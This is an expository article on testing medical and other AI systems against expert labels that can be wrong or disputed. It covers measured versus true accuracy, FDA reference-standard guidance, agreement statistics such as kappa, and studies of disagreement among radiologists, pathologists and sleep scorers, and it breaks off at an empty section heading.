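# Testing AI systems against experts who disagree and make mistakes

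## What a test score means when experts supply the answers

Developers usually test an AI system by comparing its answers with a set of answers they treat as correct. In arithmetic, a computer can check these reference answers. In medical imaging, pathology and self-driving cars, people supply them. Radiologists read the scans, pathologists grade the tissue, and annotators mark the pedestrians in camera footage. These people disagree with one another and occasionally agree on the wrong answer, so the score measures how often a system matches the people who labelled the test, not how often it is right. The difference hardly matters for a system far worse than the experts, but it starts to matter when the system is about as good as they are, or when its developer wants to claim that it almost never fails.

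A model reads a chest X-ray and reports a nodule that looks like lung cancer. Three radiologists read the same image. One also sees the nodule, but the other two see only a blood vessel passing behind a rib. The team building the test set records only the majority's answer, "negative", so the scoring script counts the model's answer as a mistake. If the patient does turn out to have cancer, the model lost a point for a correct answer.

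Real test sets are made in much this way. Duggan, Reicher and Shetty (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had six radiologists review each of 1,100 chest X-rays for six findings, including nodules. They compared three ways of reaching a label: one reader's opinion, a panel's majority vote and a panel's discussion. These methods can give the same image different labels, and the model's score changes with the label.

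### A thousand cases

The *target condition* is what the label should record, here whether the patient has lung cancer. A *labeller* is a person or panel whose judgement supplies an answer for training or scoring a system. The *reference standard* is the procedure that supplies the answers for scoring, here a majority vote of three radiologists, and those answers may be wrong. *Prevalence* is the share of cases in which the target condition is present. *Sensitivity* is the share of those cases that test positive, and *specificity* is the share of the remaining cases that test negative. *Measured accuracy* is how often the system matches the reference standard, and *true accuracy* is how often it matches the target condition.

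Some invented numbers show how these come apart. Suppose 1,000 patients have an X-ray and 100 of them have cancer, a prevalence of 10%.

| Model's answer | Panel's label | Cancer present | Cancer absent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 82 | 6 | match |
| positive | negative | 8 | 30 | mismatch |
| negative | positive | 6 | 12 | mismatch |
| negative | negative | 4 | 852 | match |
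| Total | | 100 | 900 | |

The model flags 90 of the 100 patients with cancer and clears 864 of the 900 healthy patients, so its sensitivity is 90%, its specificity 96% and its true accuracy 95.4%. A developer who has only the panel's labels can't calculate any of these figures, because the labels don't show where the panel is wrong. The model flags 88 of the 106 patients the panel labels as having cancer and clears 856 of the 894 it labels as healthy. The developer would therefore report a sensitivity of 83.0%, a specificity of 95.7% and a measured accuracy of 94.4%.

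The two accuracy figures differ by only one point, but the sets of cases they count as errors differ more. In 20 of the 56 mismatches, the panel was wrong and the model was right. Another 10 cases, out of the model's 46 real errors, are *hidden failures*, which the reference standard scores as correct because the panel made the same mistake. How close the two totals are depends on how many mistakes the model and the panel share. If only that overlap changed, and the sensitivity and specificity of both stayed fixed, the measured error rate could be anywhere from 2.0% to 7.6% while the true rate remained 4.6%.

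### The steps of a verification claim

A *verification claim* is a statement, backed by test results, that a system's error rate is below a stated limit, for instance that a model misreads fewer than 5% of X-rays. The argument for such a claim has four steps, and each depends on the labels.

The developer first draws a sample of cases that should resemble those the system will be used on. Labels often affect which cases are included. When a disease is rare, researchers sometimes use the reference standard to find extra positive cases for the sample. A team may also drop the scans on which its specialists could not agree, which removes the hard cases. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic devices, warns in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) that leaving difficult cases out of a study makes the device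 look better than it is.

Recording one label per case assumes that each case has one right answer and that the labelling procedure found it. The developer then counts every mismatch with the label as the system's error and every match as a correct answer. In the table above, that rule is wrong 30 times in 1,000, 20 times against the system and 10 times in its favour.

The last step is to infer an error rate from the sample. With 56 mismatches in 1,000 cases, the estimate is 5.6%, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 4.2% to 7.0%. The true rate of 4.6% falls inside it only because the interval is wide. If the developer collects 100,000 cases and the same panel labels them with the same habits, the interval shrinks to between 5.5% and 5.7%, which excludes the true rate. Confidence intervals account for chance in the choice of cases but not for systematic error in the labels.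 FDA warns that more subjects "will do nothing to reduce bias".

Here the bias makes a model that meets a 5% limit appear to miss it, which is unfair to the developer but harmless to patients. A bias that makes a model look better than it is would be more worrying. If the panel and the model had shared as many mistakes as their error rates allow, the same model's measured error rate would have been 2.0%, and it would have passed a 3% limit that its true error rate exceeds.

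### Why "reference standard" and not "ground truth"

Machine-learning papers commonly call the labels in a test set "ground truth". Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask authors to stop using the term. The checklist sets out what a study of imaging AI should report, and 72 physicians, scientists, editors and statisticians completed the two survey rounds behind its 2024 update. "Ground truth" comes from meteorology, where it means what an observer on the ground sees directly, as opposed to what a distant instrument senses. A radiologist's label is not a direct observation in this sense, because the radiologist is looking at the same image as the model. Tejani and colleagues also discourage "gold standard". They prefer "reference standard" because it does not suggest that anyone knows the absolute truth.

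They also want authors to describe how they obtained the labels in enough detail for others to repeat the process, explain why they chose that method and what errors it may contain, and give the number and qualifications of the annotators. Another item covers how much annotators differ from one another and from their own earlier readings, and how the study settled discrepancies. These details help a reader judge the labels, but they don't correct the results. A paper can satisfy every item and still report a sensitivity of 83.0% for a model whose true sensitivity is 90%. In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA asks manufacturers to disclose the criteria and expertise behind their labels, but it still uses the older phrase, writing "clinical reference standard (ground truth)".

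### Reporting agreement and reporting accuracy

If the labels may be wrong, a developer can report that the model agreed with a panel on 94.4% of cases, rather than call that figure its accuracy. FDA has had a similar rule for two decades, but its scope is easy to overstate.

FDA's 2003 draft of the same *Statistical Guidance* divided comparators into "perfect" standards, with a negligible risk of error, and "imperfect" ones, and said that "sensitivity" and "specificity" were the wrong terms for comparisons with an imperfect standard. The final version, published in 2007, dropped the labels "perfect" and "imperfect". It defines a reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present, and leaves the choice of method to opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators. Any other comparator is a "non-reference standard". FDA tells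 manufacturers to avoid "sensitivity" and "specificity" only when they compare a test with a non-reference standard. In that case they should report *positive percent agreement* and *negative percent agreement*, which are calculated the same way, along with the full table of counts and a description of the comparator.

A fallible procedure can count as a reference standard if the field accepts it as the best available. An expert panel may also construct one by drawing up clinical criteria or combining several tests. The panel should do this independently of the new test's results, and ideally before anyone collects a specimen. Having three radiologists vote on each image is a looser arrangement, and whether it qualifies is a matter of convention. That classification determines which terms the manufacturer may print, but it doesn't affect how often the radiologists are wrong.

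A worked example in the guidance shows why the distinction still matters. A new test and a non-reference standard each classify 220 patients, and a reference standard, treated as the truth, finds the condition in 51 of them. Against the reference standard, the new test has a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 99.4%. Against the non-reference standard, the same calculations give 90.9% and 97.2%, so the test looks better than it is at finding the condition and worse than it is at ruling it out. The new test and the non-reference standard agree on 211 patients, but both are wrong about seven of those.

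The comparison with the fallible standard yields nine apparent errors, and the new test really makes eight, but only one patient appears on both lists. The new test was right in the other eight disagreements, and seven of its eight real errors were hidden failures. An engineer who studied the nine apparent errors to find out what was wrong with the test would see only one of its real errors.

The FDA rejects discrepant resolution, the practice of having a better judge recheck only the cases where the test and the comparator disagree, even when that judge is a reference standard. In the example, rechecking the nine disputed patients and correcting the comparator's answers raises agreement from 95.9% to 99.5%, while the test's true accuracy is 96.4%. The seven mistakes that both methods share go uncorrected because nobody rechecks cases where the methods agree. Agreement cannot fall under this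 procedure, and the FDA points out that replacing the better judge with a coin flip would also raise it. The same objection applies when an AI team rechecks only the test labels its model contradicts. An unbiased estimate of accuracy requires a reference standard and a check on at least some of the cases where model and label agree.

Agreement changes with prevalence. When FDA's example gains four times as many healthy patients, positive percent agreement drops from 90.9% to 76.8%, even though neither method has changed. Overall agreement can also be high while agreement on the positive cases is poor, which is why FDA discourages relying on it alone, or on kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance. Low agreement is hard to interpret because a new test will often disagree with its comparator whether it is worse or much better, and the table of counts doesn't show which.

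Chen, Mermel and Liu, then at Google Health, applied FDA's distinction to medical AI in a 2021 Lancet Digital Health comment, *Evaluation of artificial intelligence on a reference standard based on subjective interpretation*. They write that a study using a non-reference standard should report agreement with a comparative method instead of claiming accuracy, sensitivity and specificity. Where no gold standard exists, they would accept a proxy as a reference standard if it correlates highly with the clinical outcome. This condition is stricter than professional acceptance, and someone can check whether a proxy meets it. But checking requires outcome data for at least some patients, and a developer with that data could score the model against it directly.

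Developers cannot always report agreement with experts instead of accuracy. According to FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), US rules require performance testing based on "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" for software that marks possible abnormalities on radiology images. A manufacturer of such software therefore seems to need something it can call a reference standard, whatever the quality of the labels.

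Even when a study measures only agreement with experts, not correctness, its result applies only to a certain group of experts working in a certain way. Olayinka (2026), in *Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification of Breast-Cancer Pathology AI Agreement*, estimates how often one fixed AI system would agree with a future qualified reader about 1,144 selected cell nuclei, without claiming which of them is right. Five readers labelled the nuclei twice, first without suggestions from an algorithm and later with them. The system agreed with the readers 54.7% of the time in both rounds, but 19.6% of the individual comparisons changed from agreement to disagreement or the reverse. The forecast for a future reader working without suggestions ranged from 42% to 65%, depending on the statistical assumptions.

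In *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, Gitau (2026) doubts that there is always a true answer against which a label can be wrong. The example is multiple myeloma, a blood cancer that doctors diagnose partly by the share of plasma cells in the bone marrow, with a threshold of 10%. Plasma cells range gradually from normal to abnormal, and Gitau holds that when two specialists disagree about a borderline cell, neither is simply wrong. A test accuracy of 94% would then mean that the model fits a professional standard, not that it matches clinical reality 94% of the time. This argument is persuasive for borderline cells but much less so for the X-ray at the start, where a biopsy or the later course of the illness could show that the two radiologists in the majority were mistaken. Whether the argument applies depends on the target condition, and a single test set can contain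 both kinds of case.

Whichever word the developer uses, errors in the labels limit what the score can show. The panel is wrong about 30 patients in the thousand-case test above, so a flawless system would score 97.0%, and that score could not establish an error rate below 3%. A system that repeated every one of the panel's mistakes would score 100%. Developers of medical and driving systems often want to claim error rates far lower than 3%, but a score based on labels this unreliable could not establish them.

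## How much experts disagree, and how agreement is measured

A developer can measure how much experts disagree by giving several of them the same cases and counting how often their answers differ, but a panel's labels don't show where the panel is wrong. Researchers have measured disagreement in readings of medical images and signals such as brain waves and, in OpenAI's HealthBench, in doctors' judgements of chatbot answers. They report the results using different statistics, so 94% agreement in one study can be worse than 75% in another.

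### Percent agreement and kappa

*Percent agreement* is the share of cases to which two labellers give the same label. Suppose two radiologists read the same 1,000 X-rays. Each calls 100 positive, including 60 that both call positive.

| | Second reader positive | Second reader negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader positive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| First reader negative | 40 | 860 | 900 |
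| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Two experts agree on 920 of 1,000 X-rays, or 92%, but most of those are the 860 that both called negative. Of the 140 X-rays that at least one of them called positive, they agree on only 60, or 43%.

Two readers who picked their positives at random would also agree often. If each calls 10% of cases positive, both will say "positive" on 1% of cases by chance (0.1 × 0.1) and "negative" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), which makes 82% in total. *Cohen's kappa* takes the agreement beyond chance and divides it by the most that was possible:

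kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.56. The readers agreed 10 percentage points more often than expected by chance, out of a possible 18. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance-level agreement and negative for agreement below chance. Many medical papers describe kappa with a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The cut-offs are conventions, and a "substantial" kappa doesn't mean the labels are good enough to test a system.

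Several variants handle more complicated data. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses on an ordered scale, so a disagreement between "severe" and "moderate" lowers the score less than one between "severe" and "healthy". *Fleiss' kappa* handles more than two labellers by comparing the observed share of agreeing pairs to the share expected from how often the whole group uses each label. *Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it also works when some labels are missing or when the labels are ranks or measurements.

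The choice of statistic can change how much experts appear to agree. In *Development and validation of a supervised deep learning algorithm*, three pathologists scored 199 lung cancers for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. All three agreed on 62% of the cases, any two of them agreed on 75%, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.61.

### Why kappa falls when a condition is rare

Kappa depends on prevalence even when the readers' skill stays the same. Two readers who each have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and whose errors are independent, are both right on 81% of cases and both wrong on 1%, so they agree on 82% of cases at any prevalence. Below 50% prevalence, kappa falls as the condition gets rarer, because both readers call more cases negative and chance agreement rises.

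| Prevalence | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 82% | 50% | 0.64 |
| 10% | 82% | 70% | 0.39 |
| 1% | 82% | 81% | 0.07 |

The low kappa in the last row is informative, though statisticians often call this result a paradox. At a prevalence of 1%, about 11 in 12 of each reader's positive calls are false alarms, and the two readers raise most of them on different patients. Their positive labels are therefore close to worthless as a reference, which is not apparent from the 82% agreement. But it is impossible to tell from the kappa of 0.07 whether the readers are unskilled or the condition is rare.

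When most cases have the same correct label, experts can agree on nearly all of them and still have a low kappa. In *Temporal and sleep stage‐dependent agreement in manual scoring of respiratory events* (Pitkänen, Pitkänen and colleagues, 2024), ten scorers from seven sleep centres marked every interruption of breathing in 50 overnight recordings. Compared second by second, the scorers agreed 94% of the time, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.32 because most seconds of sleep contain no interruption. For one rare kind of interruption, agreement rounded to 100% and kappa was 0.05. The two measures can also rank tasks in opposite orders. In *Towards a New Standard*, a study of a microscope for breast cancer surgery, two pathologists agreed 98.6% of the time on whether a specimen was fit for assessment and 93.8% of the time on the type of tumour. Kappa was 0.65 for fitness and 0.88 for tumour type,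 because nearly all the specimens were fit.

Some researchers prefer *Gwet's AC1*, which has the same form as kappa but a chance term that shrinks when one label dominates. For the two radiologists with 60 shared positives, chance agreement is 18% under AC1 and 82% under kappa, so AC1 is 0.90 while kappa is 0.56. A reader who saw only the AC1 would think the labels much more reliable than a reader who saw only the kappa. Printing the full table of counts, as the FDA recommends, avoids this problem.

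### Breast biopsies

Pathologists disagree about biopsies too, so a biopsy might not settle the dispute over the X-ray nodule in the first section. *Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens* (Elmore, Longton and colleagues, 2015) reports a study of 115 practising pathologists from eight US states. Each read 60 slides from a set of 240, one per biopsy, for a total of 6,900 readings. Three internationally recognised specialists had already read all 240 slides independently, then met to agree on a reference diagnosis for each.

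The diagnoses fall into four groups. The mildest is benign tissue. *Atypia* means abnormal-looking cells that aren't cancer but raise the risk of it. In *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), abnormal cells are still confined to the milk ducts, and in invasive carcinoma they have spread into the surrounding tissue. The pathologists matched the panel in 75.3% of readings, which works out at a kappa of about 0.66. Agreement varied widely by diagnosis:

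| Panel's diagnosis | Readings | Read as benign | Read as atypia | Read as DCIS | Read as invasive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2,070 | 87% | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| Atypia | 2,070 | 35% | 48% | 17% | under 1% |
| DCIS | 2,097 | 6% | 7% | 84% | 3% |
| Invasive carcinoma | 663 | under 1% | 0% | 3% | 96% |

When the panel diagnosed atypia, a practising pathologist was slightly more likely to give a different diagnosis than to agree. These differing diagnoses, which may or may not have been errors, were sometimes more serious than the panel's and sometimes less serious, and some would have changed treatment. If a pathologist reads atypia as ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), the patient may have unnecessary surgery or radiotherapy.

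Even the three specialists, reading independently, all agreed on only 180 of the 240 biopsies, or 75%. Their first readings matched the panel's final diagnosis 90.3% of the time overall and 80% of the time for atypia. Both figures are inflated because each specialist had a say in the final diagnosis. Elmore and colleagues also checked whether the result depended on the panel's choices. In 17 cases, the specialists had initially disagreed and their final diagnosis differed from the most common one among the 115 pathologists. Replacing the panel's diagnosis with the most common one in those cases, or dropping the cases, changed the result little.

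The 75.3% is not an estimate of how often pathologists agree at work. The researchers deliberately made 30% of the set atypia, a diagnosis that accounts for only 4% to 10% of breast biopsies, and the participants couldn't ask for more slides, special stains or a second opinion. The mix of cases also affects how often a panel would agree with a diagnosis. In the test set, the panel called 15% of the participants' atypia readings benign. In ordinary practice, a panel would downgrade half of atypia diagnoses and one in five DCIS diagnoses, according to The ASCO Post's report on a follow-up analysis of the same data. Ordinary practice includes many more benign biopsies, so false calls of atypia make up a larger share of all atypia diagnoses.

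### Retinal photographs and chest X-rays

Graders judge the severity of *diabetic retinopathy*, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from photographs of the back of the eye. They have to spot features as small as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. Kappas between graders have commonly ranged from 0.40 to 0.65.

Specialist centres can do much better. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale*, Domalpally, Trane and colleagues (2018) asked certified readers with more than ten years' experience to grade 129 eyes on a 12-step scale. They ran each of three grading procedures twice, including one in which a senior reader settled disagreements, and weighted kappa between the two runs was above 0.8 for all three. The readers' experience surely helped, but so did the study's design. All the readers worked at one centre, weighted kappa counts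 near misses as partial agreement, and the researchers picked eyes from across the whole scale, which keeps chance agreement low. A developer who hires graders from ordinary clinics shouldn't expect agreement that high.

Public labels for chest X-rays often come only indirectly from experts. A program produced the labels for MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two of the largest collections with about 600,000 images between them, by searching radiologists' written reports for mentions of disease. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two board-certified radiologists checked 120 images from each collection, 20 for each of six labels. The radiologists accepted 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 49% and 50% in CheXpert. They accepted most of the "no finding" labels, but only 15% to 45% of the pneumonia labels, depending on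 the radiologist and the collection.

The labelling program caused much of this. In one case it labelled an X-ray "pneumonia" because the report contained the word, although the radiologist had written that nothing suggested pneumonia. When the two radiologists rejected a label, the original report usually supported them. So the audit mostly measures how badly the software interpreted the experts' reports, and any disagreement between radiologists is in addition to that.

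The sample doesn't show that half of all the labels in these collections are wrong. It gave equal weight to common and rare labels. It also treated the collections' "lung lesion" label as lung cancer, so a radiologist could reject "lung cancer" on an image where "lung lesion" was correct. Even so, a developer who tests a pneumonia detector against these labels is using answers that two radiologists mostly rejected.

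### Brain waves and sleep

An electroencephalogram (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus*, Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues (2026) asked between five and seven experts to classify each of 604 EEGs from a portable headband and decide whether it showed status epilepticus, a state of prolonged seizure that needs urgent treatment. The five experts who read every recording agreed on the overall classification 70.5% of the time, with an AC1 of 0.67. Both figures cover only the 572 recordings for which a majority chose the same label, so they leave out some of the most contested ones.

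Experts agreed closely on status epilepticus, but almost entirely about recordings that didn't show it. At least 80% of them gave the same answer for 582 of the 604 recordings (96.4%), and that answer was yes for only two. A majority of the full group found eight cases, while panels of three found anywhere from 4 to 18, depending on who was on the panel. A developer who chose one panel of three over another could end up with more than four times as many positives in a test set.

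The experts read recordings from fewer electrodes than a standard EEG uses and had no patient history, which probably made them disagree more. Some of the authors work for Ceribell, which makes the headband and the AI system under test and stands to benefit from evidence that experts are unreliable. However, earlier work that Alsherbini and colleagues cite also found a kappa of only 0.34 between experts looking for seizures.

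Sleep staging is a more routine task, and experts agree on it more, though agreement varies by stage. Scorers assign each short stretch of the night to wakefulness, REM sleep or one of three other stages. In *Multicentre sleep‐stage scoring agreement in the Sleep Revolution project*, which used the same 50 recordings as the breathing study, observed agreement was 79.1% and Fleiss' kappa was 0.71. Kappa was 0.86 for REM sleep but only 0.41 for N1, the light sleep between waking and deeper stages, so the overall figure is of little use in judging a system meant to detect N1. Agreement on N1 is also low in other studies. *ZleepAnlystNet* cites a meta-analysis with a kappa of 0.76 overall and 0.24 for N1, and in one dataset in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity* the figures are 0.62 and 0.32.

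Small differences in scoring can also change a diagnosis. Doctors grade sleep apnoea by the number of breathing interruptions per hour, and the ten scorers' hourly counts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (a measure of agreement for numerical readings) of 0.93. Yet all ten chose the same severity category for only 34% of the 50 people, and individual scorers judged anywhere from 26% to 52% of the people free of the disorder. Many counts were close to a threshold between categories, and 22% were within one interruption per hour of one. Pitkänen and colleagues had also let the scorers start from an automatic analysis and correct it, as they would in a clinic, which if anything should have brought their answers closer together.

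### The same reader twice

Experts also contradict themselves. When breast pathologists reread the same slides at least nine months later, they repeat a diagnosis of atypia only about half the time, which is little better than their agreement with one another. They repeat a diagnosis of invasive cancer more than 90% of the time.

Readers are more consistent when the features are clearer and the gap between readings is shorter. Wharton, Ranger-Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Roche Digital Pathology Dx whole slide imaging system*, asked six pathologists to identify 23 kinds of tissue feature in marked regions of slides, then to repeat part of the task at least two weeks later. The pathologists matched their own earlier answers 88.1% of the time (individuals ranged from 80.0% to 97.6%) and one another's answers 90.1% of the time.

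People in the study appeared to agree with their colleagues more than with themselves, which would be strange. A mistake in the study's forms probably explains part of this. Some early forms offered "none of the above", which was never the right answer. Without those responses, self-agreement rises to 92.9%. The study was the manufacturer's own evaluation of its slide scanner, and a screening pathologist had chosen regions that contained the features, so the results provide little evidence about difficult diagnoses.

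The University of Iowa's *Intergrader Reliability Statistics for COMS gradings* reports how well two graders of eye photographs agreed with their own earlier readings and with each other. For microaneurysms, the graders' kappas with their own earlier readings were 0.81 and 0.66, and the kappa between them was 0.55. For laser scars, the figures were 0.85, 0.69 and 0.49. Each grader was fairly consistent, but their judgments differed somewhat from each other's. For cotton wool spots, which are pale patches on the retina, though, the two graders agreed with each other (0.67) slightly better than the less consistent one agreed with their own earlier readings (0.62).

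Readers can agree with themselves and still be wrong, for example by missing the same kind of tumour every time. Self-disagreement is more informative, because if a case has one right answer, a reader who gives two different answers was wrong at least once.

### What agreement shows about accuracy

Two readers who are each right on 90% of yes-or-no cases, with independent errors, agree on 82% of them. Agreement of 82% implies that the readers are 90% accurate only if they are equally accurate, their errors are independent and they are right more often than not. The last condition is needed because two readers who are each right on 10% of cases would also agree on 82%.

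The assumption most likely to fail is that readers' errors are independent. For example, two readers might assess 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have lung cancer. Ten of the tumours lie behind the heart, where both readers learned to dismiss faint shadows. If they get every other case right, they agree on all 1,000 patients and their kappa is 1, even though both missed 10% of the cancers. Adding another reader with the same training wouldn't reveal the missed cancers.

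A diagnosis of acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe inflammation of the lungs, requires cloudy areas in both lungs on a chest X-ray or CT scan. *Agreement between chest radiograph and computed tomography* (Caldonazzo, Herpe and colleagues, 2026) reports on 277 ventilated patients at a French hospital who had both kinds of image. Two intensive-care doctors independently read the X-rays, and radiologists' readings of the CT scans served as the reference standard. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.42 between the two doctors. Measured against CT, their kappas were 0.29 and 0.44, and they were correct for 75% and 78% of patients.

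These figures imply that the two doctors agreed on about 76% of patients. Given their sensitivity and specificity, they would have agreed on only about 64% if their errors had been independent. The extra agreement includes shared mistakes. The figures also imply that both doctors were wrong about roughly 32 patients, twice the 16 or so expected from independent errors.

The limits of X-rays probably account for some of this. When CT showed disease only in the lower lungs, the doctors detected it on X-ray in 67% and 54% of patients. A third doctor reading the same X-rays would probably have missed many of the same patients. CT is not perfect either, and Caldonazzo and colleagues didn't measure how often the radiologists agreed on the CT diagnosis.

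Even without an outside reference, the rate of disagreement sets a minimum for the error rate. The two radiologists who disagreed on 80 of 1,000 X-rays can't both have been right about those 80, so they made at least 80 mistakes between them, an average error rate of at least 4%. The true rate could be much higher, because both could have been wrong on any number of the other 920. In the biopsy study, the pathologists and the panel differed in 24.7% of readings. If every slide has one correct diagnosis, their two error rates must add up to at least 24.7%, but the figure doesn't show how much of the error was the panel's. Elmore and colleagues point out that there is no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict what happens to patients any better than those of the 115 pathologists, which is a reason not to assume that the pathologists made most of the errors.

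Agreement between experts also doesn't cap the score a good system can get. If two readers are each 90% accurate on yes-or-no cases and make independent errors, they agree with each other on 82% of cases, but a flawless system would agree with each of them on 90%. A system can therefore agree with experts more often than they agree with each other because it is more accurate than they are, but it can also do so by repeating their mistakes. A system that matches a 90% accurate reader on 82% of yes-or-no cases could be anywhere from 72% to 92% accurate.

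## Why experts disagree: mistakes, ambiguity and different standards

Disagreement between experts shows that someone is wrong only if the case has one right label. Some cases don't have one, so two test sets can have the same rate of disagreement, one because experts read carelessly and the other because the question was badly defined. Hiring readers who are more careful would help only with the first.

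The simplest cause of disagreement is a mistake. The case has an answer that the labeller could have found but missed, perhaps because they were tired or inexperienced. More time or a second look would resolve the disagreement.

In an *ambiguous case*, the available information isn't enough to determine which label is right. A photograph of a growth on the skin may fit both melanoma and a harmless cluster of blood vessels. Looking at the photograph for longer won't help, but more information, such as a biopsy, might. If the patient does have melanoma, "harmless" is still a label error, even though more care wouldn't have prevented it.

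Experts may also use different thresholds for diagnosis. Two experts can see the same features and agree on how severe they look, yet only one diagnoses disease. An agreed definition would resolve their disagreement, but more time or a better image would not.

Eye specialists can largely agree on which cases are more severe but give different diagnoses because they apply different standards. Premature babies can develop abnormal blood vessels in the retina, which doctors call "plus disease" once the abnormality is severe enough. Campbell, Kalpathy-Cramer and colleagues (2016), in *Plus Disease in Retinopathy of Prematurity*, asked eight experts to classify images as plus, pre-plus or normal. Agreement was low, with an average weighted kappa of 0.30, but each expert was consistently stricter or more lenient than the others because each had a different cut-off for how much abnormality counts.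 In a companion paper of the same name, Kalpathy-Cramer, Campbell and colleagues (2016) asked six experts to compare pairs of images and say which was worse. The resulting severity rankings had an average correlation of 0.84, although the same experts' classifications had a kappa of only 0.27.

### A borderline biopsy

All three causes appear in disputes over atypia, the breast diagnosis on which practising pathologists matched the expert panel only 48% of the time. El Sheikh, Mansour and colleagues (2024), in *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, asked 13 breast specialists whether atypia was present in each of ten biopsies on which a local group had failed to agree. In the UK, a woman with this kind of atypia has a further biopsy and, if that finds no cancer, yearly mammograms for five years, while a woman without it returns to routine screening.

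The specialists agreed 64.1% of the time when they read the slides alone, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.22. After two online meetings, agreement rose to 77.2%. Two biopsies had initially split them 9–4 and 11–2 in favour of atypia, but the 11 specialists who voted again were unanimous on both. The minority's original votes may have been mistakes, if they had overlooked something that a colleague then pointed out, or the minority may have yielded to the majority.

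More information settled the disagreement over another biopsy, on which the specialists first voted 8–5. They could not confidently identify some larger cells on the original slide. Extra stains and fresh sections showed a uniform population of abnormal cells, and the specialists agreed on atypia. Sometimes the missing information is already in the recording but not on the screen. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), three sleep technologists discussed disputed recordings, and some disputes ended as soon as someone adjusted the display.

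Specialists needed a clearer definition of atypia to settle the most contested biopsies. Some took loss of polarity, meaning that the cells no longer line up in one direction, as a sign of atypia, while others took it as a sign that there was none. Looking at a biopsy again can't settle how to interpret a feature, and the vote on one of these biopsies only moved from 7–6 to 5–4 on a second look. El Sheikh and colleagues suggest clearer criteria, such as a size cut-off, even an arbitrary one.

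Some pathologists already use such a cut-off to separate atypia from DCIS. *Atypical Ductal Hyperplasia at the Margin of Lumpectomy* describes a definition under which cells that look like low-grade DCIS count as atypia if they occupy fewer than two ducts or less than 2 mm. The review calls this distinction quantitative rather than biological. A rule like this can make labels more repeatable without making them better at predicting which patients will develop cancer. Outcomes could not have settled the ten disputes either, because El Sheikh and colleagues had chosen only patients whose follow-up biopsy was benign and whose next mammogram was normal.

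Disputes about criteria seem to be common even among leading specialists. Allison, Reisch and colleagues (2014), in *Understanding diagnostic variability in breast pathology*, analysed 16 hours of meetings in which three pathologists discussed 201 biopsies, in preparation for the breast biopsy study by Elmore and colleagues. Some disagreements came from poor slides, and others from recording a written diagnosis under the wrong category. But when the cause lay with the pathologists, they mostly disagreed about whether a biopsy met the criteria, especially for atypia. The panel still reached a consensus on every case. A panel can therefore agree on a label even when the dispute is about a definition, so its agreement isn't evidence that the case had one right answer.

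### Annotation uncertainty and inherent uncertainty

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) divides uncertainty in labels into two types. *Annotation uncertainty* comes from flaws in the labelling process, such as mistakes, bias and inexperience, and more labellers, better training or better tools reduce it. *Inherent uncertainty* comes from the limited information in the case, and more labellers don't reduce it. Different standards don't fit this division well, because the paper lists subjective tasks under annotation uncertainty but puts categories that experts haven't agreed on under inherent uncertainty.

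They apply the division to photographs of skin conditions. Six dermatologists ranked the conditions that one growth might be. Five listed melanoma as a possibility, but only one put it alone in first place. It's hard to tell from these rankings whether the photograph is ambiguous or some of the dermatologists are wrong. When experienced labellers keep disagreeing, the case may be ambiguous, or it may be easy but the instructions unclear.

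Agreement can mislead in the same way. If experts as a whole would split evenly on an image, three chosen at random will still be unanimous a quarter of the time. Collecting many more labels per case reduces this problem. Stutz and colleagues also examined a set of small everyday photographs with about 50 labels each and found 178 on which people tended to disagree. With that many labellers, a few careless ones are unlikely to explain the disagreement, so the images themselves are probably ambiguous.

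Researchers can also ask annotators why they disagreed. The annotators in *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic online comments, reviewed their own disagreements. They had originally given identical answers for 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside cases where they accepted more than one answer as correct, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had interpreted a comment differently. This method relies on annotators recognising their own mistakes, which is harder with biopsies than with online comments.

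Terminology adds to the confusion. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) defines an error as a failure to follow the instructions, and ambiguity as instructions that don't determine the label. By these definitions, the dispute about polarity is ambiguity, even though everyone could see the cells clearly. The paper lists retraining, feedback and removing annotators as remedies for error, but none of these would supply the missing rule.

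### Level, pattern and occasion noise

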